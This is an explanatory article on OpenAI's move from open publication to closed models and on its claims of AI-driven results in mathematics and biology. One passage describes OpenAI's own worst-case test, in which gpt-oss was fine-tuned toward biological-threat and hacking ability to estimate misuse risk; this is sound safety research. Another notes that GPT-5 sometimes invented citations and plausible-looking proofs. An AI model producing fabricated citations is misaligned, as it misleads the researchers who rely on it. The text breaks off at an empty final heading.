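# OpenAI's move from open publication to closed models, and its ambitions in science

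## What OpenAI promised in 2015, and how its leaders explained the change

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, founded it in December 2015 with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever and others, as a laboratory that would encourage its staff to publish. Its long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that operate on their own and do most paid work better than people. OpenAI still says AGI should benefit everyone, and since September 2025 it has run an effort called OpenAI for Science to speed up discovery. But it no longer tells outsiders how it builds its leading models.

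OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for its models, and by 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, according to The Fletcher School. In October 2025, under a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a declared public purpose. The nonprofit kept formal control, while investors and employees received almost three-quarters of the company, Fortune (2026) reported.

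### What a developer can share

"Open" can refer to a model's research paper, code, weights or training data. A paper describes a method, and a rival with enough skill and money can try to rebuild the result from it. Having the code saves some of that work, but training a large model still takes data and a great deal of compute (computing power). The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and keep it. A model whose weights anyone may download is called open-weight. Access to the training data lets outsiders see what a model learned from, and so guess where it will fail.

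A developer can give people access to a model without releasing any of this. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and training details private and lets people use the model through a website or an API, a paid connection through which outside software sends requests to the developer's computers. The developer can change the terms of use. A chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users and still be closed in every other sense. Sutskever and Altman both use "open source" loosely, mostly to mean releasing the model itself.

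### The promises

In its announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said that being a nonprofit allowed it to put human benefit first, because its research would be "free from financial obligations". Its commitments to openness varied in strength. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code". Any patents would "be shared with the world", and the laboratory would "freely collaborate" with people at many other institutions.

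Only the patent clause is a commitment that somebody could later check, and it required nothing of OpenAI until OpenAI had patents. The publishing clause only encouraged individual researchers to publish, which left the organisation free to hold work back. The 2015 text does not mention weights or training data, but this may mean little, since the laboratory had not yet built anything.

OpenAI made much firmer commitments in its 2016 application for tax exemption than in its certificate of incorporation. The certificate, signed three days before the announcement and attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, committed the nonprofit to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek to" and "when applicable" left it a lot of discretion. *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued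 company*, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, quotes the tax application, which the AP got from OpenAI. In the application, OpenAI called sharing its research central to its mission, undertook to release results regularly and to share software under open-source licences, and wrote that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment".

A company spokesperson told the AP that OpenAI's mission had stayed the same while its means had evolved. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, thought the application was typical and saw nothing improper in a later change of plan, so long as OpenAI reported it on its annual returns, which it did. OpenAI plainly told the tax authorities that its research would be free to all, although its 2015 announcement did not promise to give everything away.

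Openness also had a safety rationale at the time. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes Musk's argument that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would hold a decisive advantage. Altman later gave a more practical explanation. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from 2025, he said the founders chose a nonprofit because they expected to be a research lab. They had no product or business model and planned to publish papers.

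### The explanations, in order

The first known argument for sharing less came three weeks after OpenAI was announced. On 2 January 2016, Sutskever emailed Musk, Altman and Brockman about an article on "hard takeoff", a scenario in which an AI's abilities increase very quickly. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the technology drew nearer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

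The public learned of this only in March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) released the exchange in reply to a lawsuit from Musk. In the main text of its post, the company cut Sutskever's sentence off with an ellipsis. VentureBeat printed the rest, in which Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes". The email is good evidence that at least one founder had a safety argument for secrecy years before OpenAI had anything to sell. It is also evidence that he valued openness, for the time being, as a way to hire people, which job candidates reading the December announcement could not have known.

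OpenAI said some of this publicly in its 2018 Charter, which set out the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. OpenAI wrote there that it was publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter said that the company would need substantial resources, but gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less.

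In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever, then chief scientist, told two reporters that competition mattered more than safety at that point. Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an article for The Verge, quoted him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sutskever said GPT-4 had been hard to develop and many companies wanted to do the same thing. He told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would call for limits on information later, as models grew more capable.

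In the same Verge interview, Sutskever was asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. He said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." The fear he went on to describe was about AGI, which he expected to be so potent that open-sourcing it would be a bad idea, as everyone would see within a few years. But he had put competition first when explaining OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, the model in question.

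Sutskever said so again a month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). Asked whether safety had driven the closing or whether the company had needed cash from Microsoft and others, he replied that capability was "still not that high", not high enough for safety to be the driver, and that the field was "in the competitive phase". The transcript does not label its speakers line by line, but Stanford's introduction identifies the man answering as Sutskever. He had now ranked the reasons the same way three times in about six weeks. These statements are the best evidence of how a senior insider saw the matter, although Sutskever was not the chief executive and may not have spoken for everyone who had a say.

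Altman took questions on Reddit on 31 January 2025. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*, a user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights and publishing some research. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it, and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy (Willison, 2025). He added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that it was not the company's highest priority.

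DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had just released a strong open-weight model, and Altman acknowledged that it had narrowed OpenAI's lead. Fortune (2025) quoted Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, who saw value moving from models to the applications that companies build around them. In such a market, a company can benefit commercially from giving a model away. Competition now gave OpenAI a reason to open up a little, although Sutskever had cited it in 2023 as the reason to close.

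When Stratechery's interviewer suggested a few weeks later that OpenAI make its models freely available, Altman said "I think we should do that" and acknowledged that the company had been too conservative in the past. Later that year OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Altman gave less of an answer to the other half of the Reddit question, about publishing research. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) promises to resist the concentration of power and to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", but it does not promise to publish the science.

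### The case for secrecy, and the case against

The safety argument that runs through Sutskever's statements has three premises:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI could do enormous harm if someone misused it or built it carelessly.
2. Publishing the methods or the weights makes it easier for such people to get one.
3. Everyone can share in the benefits of AI without having the science.

It follows that a responsible developer should stop publishing at some level of capability. At Stanford, Sutskever illustrated the first premise with an AI that could set up a biological laboratory on its own by doing the paperwork, renting the space and hiring the technicians. The second premise covers two dangers: a reckless builder could learn the method, as in the 2016 email, or a user could get hold of a finished system, as in the Stanford example. The first danger is a reason to withhold papers and code,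 and the second is a reason to withhold weights.

The argument applies only above some threshold of capability, and Sutskever placed the models of 2023 below it. At the lower end of capability, he said, "open sourcing is a great thing". By his own account, then, safety did not yet require OpenAI to withhold details of GPT-4. A defender could answer that a laboratory that publishes everything up to the threshold leaves its rivals only the last step to work out, and the 2016 email does speak of closing gradually. That seems reasonable, but Sutskever did not make this argument when reporters asked.

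Some critics dispute the third premise on the grounds that benefits can be shared while power is not. Sutskever himself said the best argument for open source was that it prevents "concentration of power in the hands of those who are building the AI", which was also Musk's argument in 2015. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, but she objected to a company making the decision alone. She wanted independent third parties to examine the risks and judge whether a release made sense.

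Others pointed out that publication also helps careful people. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI said that without knowing the training data, nobody could tell where GPT-4 would be safe to use. He said he would not trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, asked how outside researchers could propose fixes when a model went wrong. Money is another reason for secrecy, which protects a lead over rivals and may also protect against lawsuits, because training sets gathered from the web probably contain copyrighted work. When Vincent raised this, Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters (the model's weights). He did not reply when asked whether the company could rule out pirated material.

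OpenAI and its defenders have answers to most of these objections. Sutskever agreed that the point about outside study had "merit", and said that OpenAI gave certain academic and research institutions access for that purpose. In response to the concern about power, OpenAI, in its 2024 post, cited a free version of ChatGPT that hundreds of millions of people use, and projects such as Iceland's effort to preserve its language with GPT-4. The company also said it had realised in 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. It had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Investors are unlikely to put in billions if competitors can then get OpenAI's methods for free.

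These replies answer concerns about benefits better than concerns about power. Free access spreads the use of a model, but the developer still decides who gets it, at what price and for how long, and chooses which researchers get special access. The point about money is candid and probably right, but it only explains why a business keeps secrets and has no bearing on whether secrecy makes anyone safer. Still, a company can profit from secrecy and also be right that nobody should publish instructions for building AGI. The safety argument is weaker on when publication becomes too dangerous. Altman wrote in 2026 that OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a much smaller model, was "a misplaced worry". There may well be a level at which publication becomes reckless, but that admission does not inspire confidence in the company as the sole judge of where it lies.

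### What the lawsuit brought out

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024. His complaint, which Fortune (2024) quoted, called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. But his "Yup" in the documents makes it hard to argue that he had understood the founding promise as one to open-source AGI.

The defence's closing arguments in May 2026 did not much help OpenAI's safety explanation. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the Oakland courthouse, the defence told the jury that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate to remove the open-source aim, and that it was not open source because it wanted to avoid speeding up competitors. This is a local reporter's paraphrase, not a transcript, so the exact wording should carry little weight, but the account matches what Sutskever said in 2023.

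The case ended without a ruling on any of this. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, covered only the time limit. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

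The trial and the interviews cannot settle which reason decided the matter inside the company. OpenAI's leaders cited safety in private in 2016 and in public in 2018, and by 2023 they cited competition ahead of safety. But each speaker was addressing an audience, whether recruits, reporters or a jury, and either reason alone would have led to the same choice on GPT-4. Cases where the two reasons favor different choices would be more telling, such as a model that was safe to release but valuable to keep, and judging those requires looking at what OpenAI actually released.

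## What OpenAI published and withheld, from GPT-2 to its 2026 models

OpenAI's best-known models are the GPT series, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI explained in detail how it built the early models but says far less about the recent ones. It withheld GPT-2's weights for nine months before releasing them, and it has not released the weights of any later flagship model. In 2025 it did release the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of models somewhat weaker than its best.

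| Model | Size (parameters) | Training data | Training method | Weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | Described, with a sample released | Outlined in a paper | Released in stages | Download |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Sources, amounts and proportions listed | Detailed paper | Kept | API, by application |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Secret | "Publicly available" and licensed, no more | Two steps named, no details | Kept | ChatGPT and API |
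| gpt-oss (2025) | 117 billion (larger version) | Not released | General description | Released at once | Download |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | No public figure | No detailed account | General terms only | Kept | Selected customers, then paid plans |

### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. The company called this an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged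 that some researchers could already reproduce the work.

It then released larger versions one at a time, so that it could watch what people did with each before releasing the next:

- February 2019: 124 million parameters
- May 2019: 355 million, with a large set of GPT-2's outputs to help others build detectors
- August 2019: 774 million
- 5 November 2019: the full 1.5 billion, a date that comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019)

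In the meantime OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports what the company and these partners learned.

OpenAI found little evidence of misuse. It monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but they showed little technical skill and OpenAI saw no sign of them writing code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring would miss state-backed groups, which do not plan in public. OpenAI had also not yet released its largest model, so the monitoring showed only that nobody had visibly misused the smaller ones. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies did show that misuse was possible,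 by retraining GPT-2 on extremist writing until it produced consistent propaganda for four ideologies.

Readers found GPT-2's text credible. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs, then picked the most readable three or four of 20 attempts at each model size. Readers judged the 355-million version's articles credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions reached about 75%, statistically similar to real articles. In its August announcement, OpenAI reported a wider gap in one group of readers, 72% for GPT-2 against 83% for the Times. Kreps and McCain then ran a second study without hand-picking the articles. Many readers noticed mistakes in the articles and explained them away.

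In its November announcement, OpenAI reported average credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for the three sizes, and cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Since the 774-million-parameter version was already public, this was a reasonable argument that the full model would add little risk, but it didn't show that the text was harmless.

OpenAI built a detector for machine-written text that was about 95% accurate on the full model's output, and said this was not good enough to use alone. Suppose that one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector errs 5% of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 fakes and wrongly flag 495 posts by people. In August, OpenAI had said a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A simpler detector's accuracy fell as the models grew, from 88% on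 the smallest version to 74% on the largest.

### The students who did not wait

Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, a team at Brown University built its own version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students with no experience in language modelling replicated most of OpenAI's work. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected web pages by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had. Google provided the cloud computing for training, worth about $50,000. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard datasets, and they put the weights online.

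By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but decided against it after talking to other researchers, so the delay did persuade some people to be careful. But the delay kept a comparable model from the public for only about six months. The paper had described the method, and the smaller versions provided a working example. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that under those conditions "motivated actors can still replicate results."

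A developer that wants a delay to last therefore has to withhold the method as well as the weights. The six-month GPT-2 delay was still useful because some people spent it building detectors. But the fear was that people with modest resources could produce fake text cheaply, and a $50,000 cost does little to stop a government or a well-funded criminal group.

### GPT-3: the method without the weights

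OpenAI published more about GPT-3 than about GPT-2 but released less of the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for each of eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters. It also listed the sources of the training data. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the mix, and the rest came from pages linked on Reddit, two collections of books and Wikipedia. The paper was vague in places, calling the books only "two internet-based books corpora", but a well-funded laboratory could have followed most of it.

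Brown and colleagues also admitted in the paper that a bug had left some questions from standard tests in the training data. They had tried to remove all of them, because a model that has seen a test can score well from memory. Retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect on each test and marked or left out the results they thought were inflated.

OpenAI kept the weights and, on 11 June 2020, opened an API to approved customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the model. Selling access would help pay for research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights. And OpenAI could cut off an abusive customer, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

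The second reason explains why an API is useful to small companies, but not why OpenAI could not also release the weights. The other two justify withholding them, one on commercial grounds and the other on safety grounds. At first, scientists had more difficulty getting access than customers did. OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access programme and said it was starting with "a very limited number" of researchers.

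### GPT-4: the method goes too

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing its method. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer (the standard design for language models), trained on public and licensed data to predict text and then refined with human feedback. OpenAI gave no further detail on the architecture, size, hardware, compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

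The GPT-4 report's main technical contribution was a prediction of the model's final error rate. OpenAI made the prediction before training finished, by fitting a curve to results from much smaller models. The formula was *L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*, where *L* is the error, *C* is the compute and *c* is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The prediction was accurate, and the company published a graph showing this. But even here, OpenAI withheld the amount of compute it had used. It rescaled the graph's compute axis so that GPT-4 sat at exactly 1, which still let readers see how well the curve fit.

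Many researchers objected to the secrecy, and the journal Nature reported their frustration in *GPT-4 is here* (2023). In an excerpt reprinted by Library Learning Space, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, called closed models "dead-ends in science" because only their owners could build on the research. The researcher Anna Rogers proposed that reviewers stop expecting papers to compare their results with models that nobody can reproduce (summarised in Willison, 2023).

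OpenAI had advertised GPT-4's exam results, including a score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked how much of this performance came from memorized test data. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The model regularly solved easy problems from the programming site Codeforces that dated from before 5 September 2021, but none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could produce a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

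OpenAI had addressed this concern in the report. It had searched the training data for the exam questions, rerun each exam without the ones it found, and reported the lower of the two scores. It considered the results representative. It also disclosed that part of one well-known test had accidentally been included in the training data, and left that test out. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that OpenAI's Codeforces scores were sound, since the company had used recent problems. But they objected that the search looked for three random 50-character strings from each question, so it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed.

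Neither side could settle the matter, because only OpenAI could search the data. Brown and colleagues had admitted a worse fault in 2020, but readers then could at least see which sources the data came from. OpenAI planned to share more technical details with outside parties who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency", but other scientists had to take the exam results on trust.

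### The models OpenAI did give away

OpenAI never entirely stopped releasing model weights. In a submission to the US government on open models, OpenAI (2024) cited its releases of CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It credited open weights with helping academics study how models work inside. It also gave the best concrete example in favour of keeping flagship weights closed. With Microsoft, it had caught state-backed hackers using its models and cut them off, which it could not have done if they had been running the models on their own machines. This is a good reason to withhold weights, but it has little bearing on whether to disclose what was in the training data.

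OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Their licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use and modify them, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The newsletter article *The Re-Opening of OpenAI* reported that they were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 and that the larger one had 117 billion parameters. OpenAI did not release the training data or the training code, so outsiders could not rebuild the models. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI also kept secret the methods behind its most advanced models, including GPT-5, which Fortune expected to be released that month.

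Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm someone could do with its weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web, and on contests in which players break into computer systems. The retrained versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, the retrained versions might have been slightly more capable in biology, but they did not advance the state of the art by much.

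This is a much better test than anything OpenAI did for GPT-2, when it released models and waited to see what happened. It is designed to show what a capable attacker could do, and OpenAI had recommended this kind of test to the government the year before. The test is still limited, because OpenAI ran it on its own model and set the risk threshold itself. Attackers with better training methods can also use the same weights years later.

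### The record in 2026

The most systematic outside measure of openness is an annual index that scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier, and that companies were most secretive about training data and compute. Added questions may account for some of the fall, but they are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's drop in rank. Of the six companies in every edition, OpenAI came second in 2023 and second-to-last in 2025, ahead only of Meta, according to Stanford HAI, a university institute. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that the index scored OpenAI on o3, using a report the company submitted.

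OpenAI publishes a good deal about risk. With each major model it issues a system card, a report on the model's abilities, dangers and safeguards. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, and within a week had expanded it to explain which safety tests it had designed after training and to warn that finding no failures in them does not prove the model reliable. But in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes how it built the model as "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", from which a rival or a scientist can learn almost nothing. OpenAI had forecast this shift in its 2018 Charter.

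OpenAI no longer makes some release decisions alone. In June 2026 it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners "at the request of the U.S. government", according to a company post that Thurrott quoted, and released it to the public later. Platformer wrote that by then the only important question about a new model had been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. Constellation Research reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra also went to selected customers first, with paying subscribers to follow.

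In its 2024 submission to the government, OpenAI said it would not deploy a model whose risk it rated "High" or "Critical" unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". OpenAI does the rating itself, so this rule falls short of the independent scrutiny Jess Whittlestone wanted in 2023.

In the same submission, OpenAI wrote that frontier abilities "will eventually proliferate widely", and it argued for using the time before then to strengthen defences, for example through better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It is hard to say how long secrecy can delay that spread. GPT-2's delay lasted about six months, but OpenAI had published that model's method. DeepSeek narrowed the company's lead in January 2025, almost two years after OpenAI had stopped describing how it built its flagships. Neither case gives much support to a safety argument that depends on keeping an ability from spreading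 for many years.

Two episodes help distinguish safety from competition as reasons for OpenAI's secrecy. In February 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 even though it had no product to protect, which fits its safety explanation well. In August 2025 it gave away gpt-oss, which reasons better than the original GPT-4, but still did not publish GPT-4's size. It is hard to see how publishing that number could have endangered anyone by then. A commercial motive would explain the decision better, but so would habit or caution about lawsuits, and OpenAI's releases alone are not enough to determine which it was.

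## Altman's claims about faster discovery, and the results so far

OpenAI's case for keeping its models closed depends on people benefiting from them anyway, and faster science is one of the largest benefits Altman has promised. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out new insights. That October he announced two internal goals, an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said OpenAI might fail to reach them.

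At OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September 2026, Altman said the company had reached its first goal. "We now have an AI research intern," he said, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. The closest thing to a test result was a figure from Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at the company, who said its models can finish more than a third of day-long research tasks unaided. Constantin does not define "intern" or describe the tasks.

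### OpenAI for Science

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, launched OpenAI for Science on 2 September 2025 to build "the next great scientific instrument", an AI platform that speeds up discovery. Weil (2025) planned to hire a small team of academics who were world-class in their fields, good at explaining science and "completely AI-pilled", meaning already convinced of AI's importance. Such people may be very good at finding out what a model can do, but it is strange to rely on them to judge whether it works.

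One early recruit was Alex Lupsasca, who studies black holes at Vanderbilt University and kept his professorship there. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI builds 'AI for Science' team to advance computational discovery*, he had thought AI was far from matching human researchers until GPT-5 Pro took about half an hour to rediscover the central symmetry in one of his papers.

By March 2026 the team had also built Prism, a tool for writing scientific papers. In Accelerate Science Now's *EP 15* (2026), a podcast recorded that month, Weil said that OpenAI was hiring practising mathematicians, physicists and biologists partly to teach the models. He said he wanted to see "100 scientists win 100 Nobel Prizes using our technology" rather than have OpenAI win one itself. Weil had left the company by the time the episode came out on 29 April. OpenAI continued the work and in November started a blog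 about it, which appears on the company's news page, OpenAI's *Science*.

### Mathematics

OpenAI's strongest results are in mathematics, where a correct proof is convincing no matter who or what produced it. Its first big claim in the field was wrong. In October 2025 Weil announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published, and Weil deleted the post.

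Finding forgotten solutions is useful, and a month later OpenAI listed this kind of literature search among GPT-5's abilities. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) collects case studies from mathematics, physics, biology and other fields, most of them written with university scientists. In one, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke were working on an Erdős question about sets of whole numbers in which the product of any two members, plus one, is divisible by a square larger than 1. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on, in steps of 25, form such a set. For example, 7 × 32 + 1 = 225, which is 9 × 25. Erdős asked whether any other such set with numbers up to the same limit could be larger.

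The two mathematicians were stuck on the last step of a proof. GPT-5 contributed what OpenAI called "a new idea about how one odd number breaks the pattern", and they finished it. The idea helped, but nobody knows how long they would have stayed stuck without it, or how often other mathematicians got nothing useful from GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged that the cases were "not a systematic sample" and that GPT-5 sometimes invented citations and plausible-looking proofs.

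The next major result needed much less human help. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős showed that a carefully scaled, much finer grid gives slightly more, about *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, the fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only a little faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

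The model found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. This is small, but it does not shrink as *n* grows, so the new arrangements' advantage over the grid grows without limit. The maximum is still unknown.

Erdős's grid can be understood through the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Each is a point on the plane, and they factor into primes much as ordinary integers do. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries create more pairs of points at the same distance. It used these systems to build a lattice of points in a higher-dimensional space, then mapped the lattice down to the plane. It relied on established tools from algebraic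 number theory to show that suitable number systems exist.

OpenAI privately asked outside mathematicians, including Sawin, Daniel Litt and Timothy Gowers, to check the proof. They wrote up their views without the company's direct involvement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who also contributed a commentary, complained that "there were very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited". She said this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew of those ideas. She also thought the experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's answer.

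Wood's complaint resembles Bloom's. A model trained on much of the mathematical literature can draw on work that readers of its proof have never seen, and, as with GPT-4's exam results, only OpenAI can check the training data. This makes the proof's originality harder to judge, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. The outside mathematicians also saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they had to rely on OpenAI's account of how it reached the proof. The company said it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but did not say in its announcement how many the model failed to solve.

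In August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results, from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as addressing problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. One concerns networks in which a link in one of *k* colours joins each pair of points. A large enough network must contain a triangle of a single colour, and the model showed that the size needed to guarantee one grows faster than exponentially with *k*. Another concerns how hard it is to find the nearest point in a lattice, which matters for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

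For each result, the model also wrote the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This makes a gap in the reasoning very unlikely, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. People at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with the model and took responsibility for their correctness. They did not claim authorship because they thought doing so would misrepresent who had done the mathematics.

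OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the API rates for its Sol model, or about $200 each. The estimate excludes the human work on the manuscripts, and OpenAI called the ten "a selection" but did not say how many attempts failed. Even if the model had tried 1,000 problems at the same average cost and solved only these ten, each solution would have cost $20,000, which is cheap for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for a decade.

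### Biology

One of the November 2025 case studies included a laboratory test, which matters because a plausible biological explanation can still be wrong. Derya Unutmaz and his colleagues had tried for months to explain a change in human immune cells. GPT-5 suggested a likely mechanism within minutes of being shown an unpublished chart, and it proposed an experiment that, according to OpenAI, proved the idea right.

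A much larger study of brain cells has so far produced only leads. OpenAI worked on it with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, an institute in California. They used an atlas of the mouse brain, for which researchers had disrupted 1,947 genes associated with disease and recorded the effects across more than 7.7 million cells. A system of 1,946 AI agents, running a model called GPT-Rosalind, connected these effects with the scientific literature in 32 minutes. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports, for example, that disrupting a gene called Dctn1 went along with greater activity in genes involved in making cholesterol, which suggested a possible link between cholesterol transport and the loss of brain cells. The researchers said experiments would have to test the idea.

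The study compared two AI systems, one with many agents and one with a single agent. Experts judged 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which. In 60 judgments, they preferred the many-agent report 45 times and the single-agent report ten times, with five ties. The many-agent system also cited more than 700 sources in its biggest task, against 11 for the single agent. But an expert can prefer a report whose explanation later turns out to be false.

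OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* opens by asking whether scientists could find clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's "in minutes instead of months". The researchers measured how long the agents took, but they estimated the months by assuming how long a person would spend on each gene and each paper, without timing anyone. They also did not report confirming any of the leads in the laboratory. The study shows that agents can get through a large dataset quickly, and it may help scientists choose their next experiments, but it is not yet evidence of a discovery about the brain.

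### A test in theoretical physics

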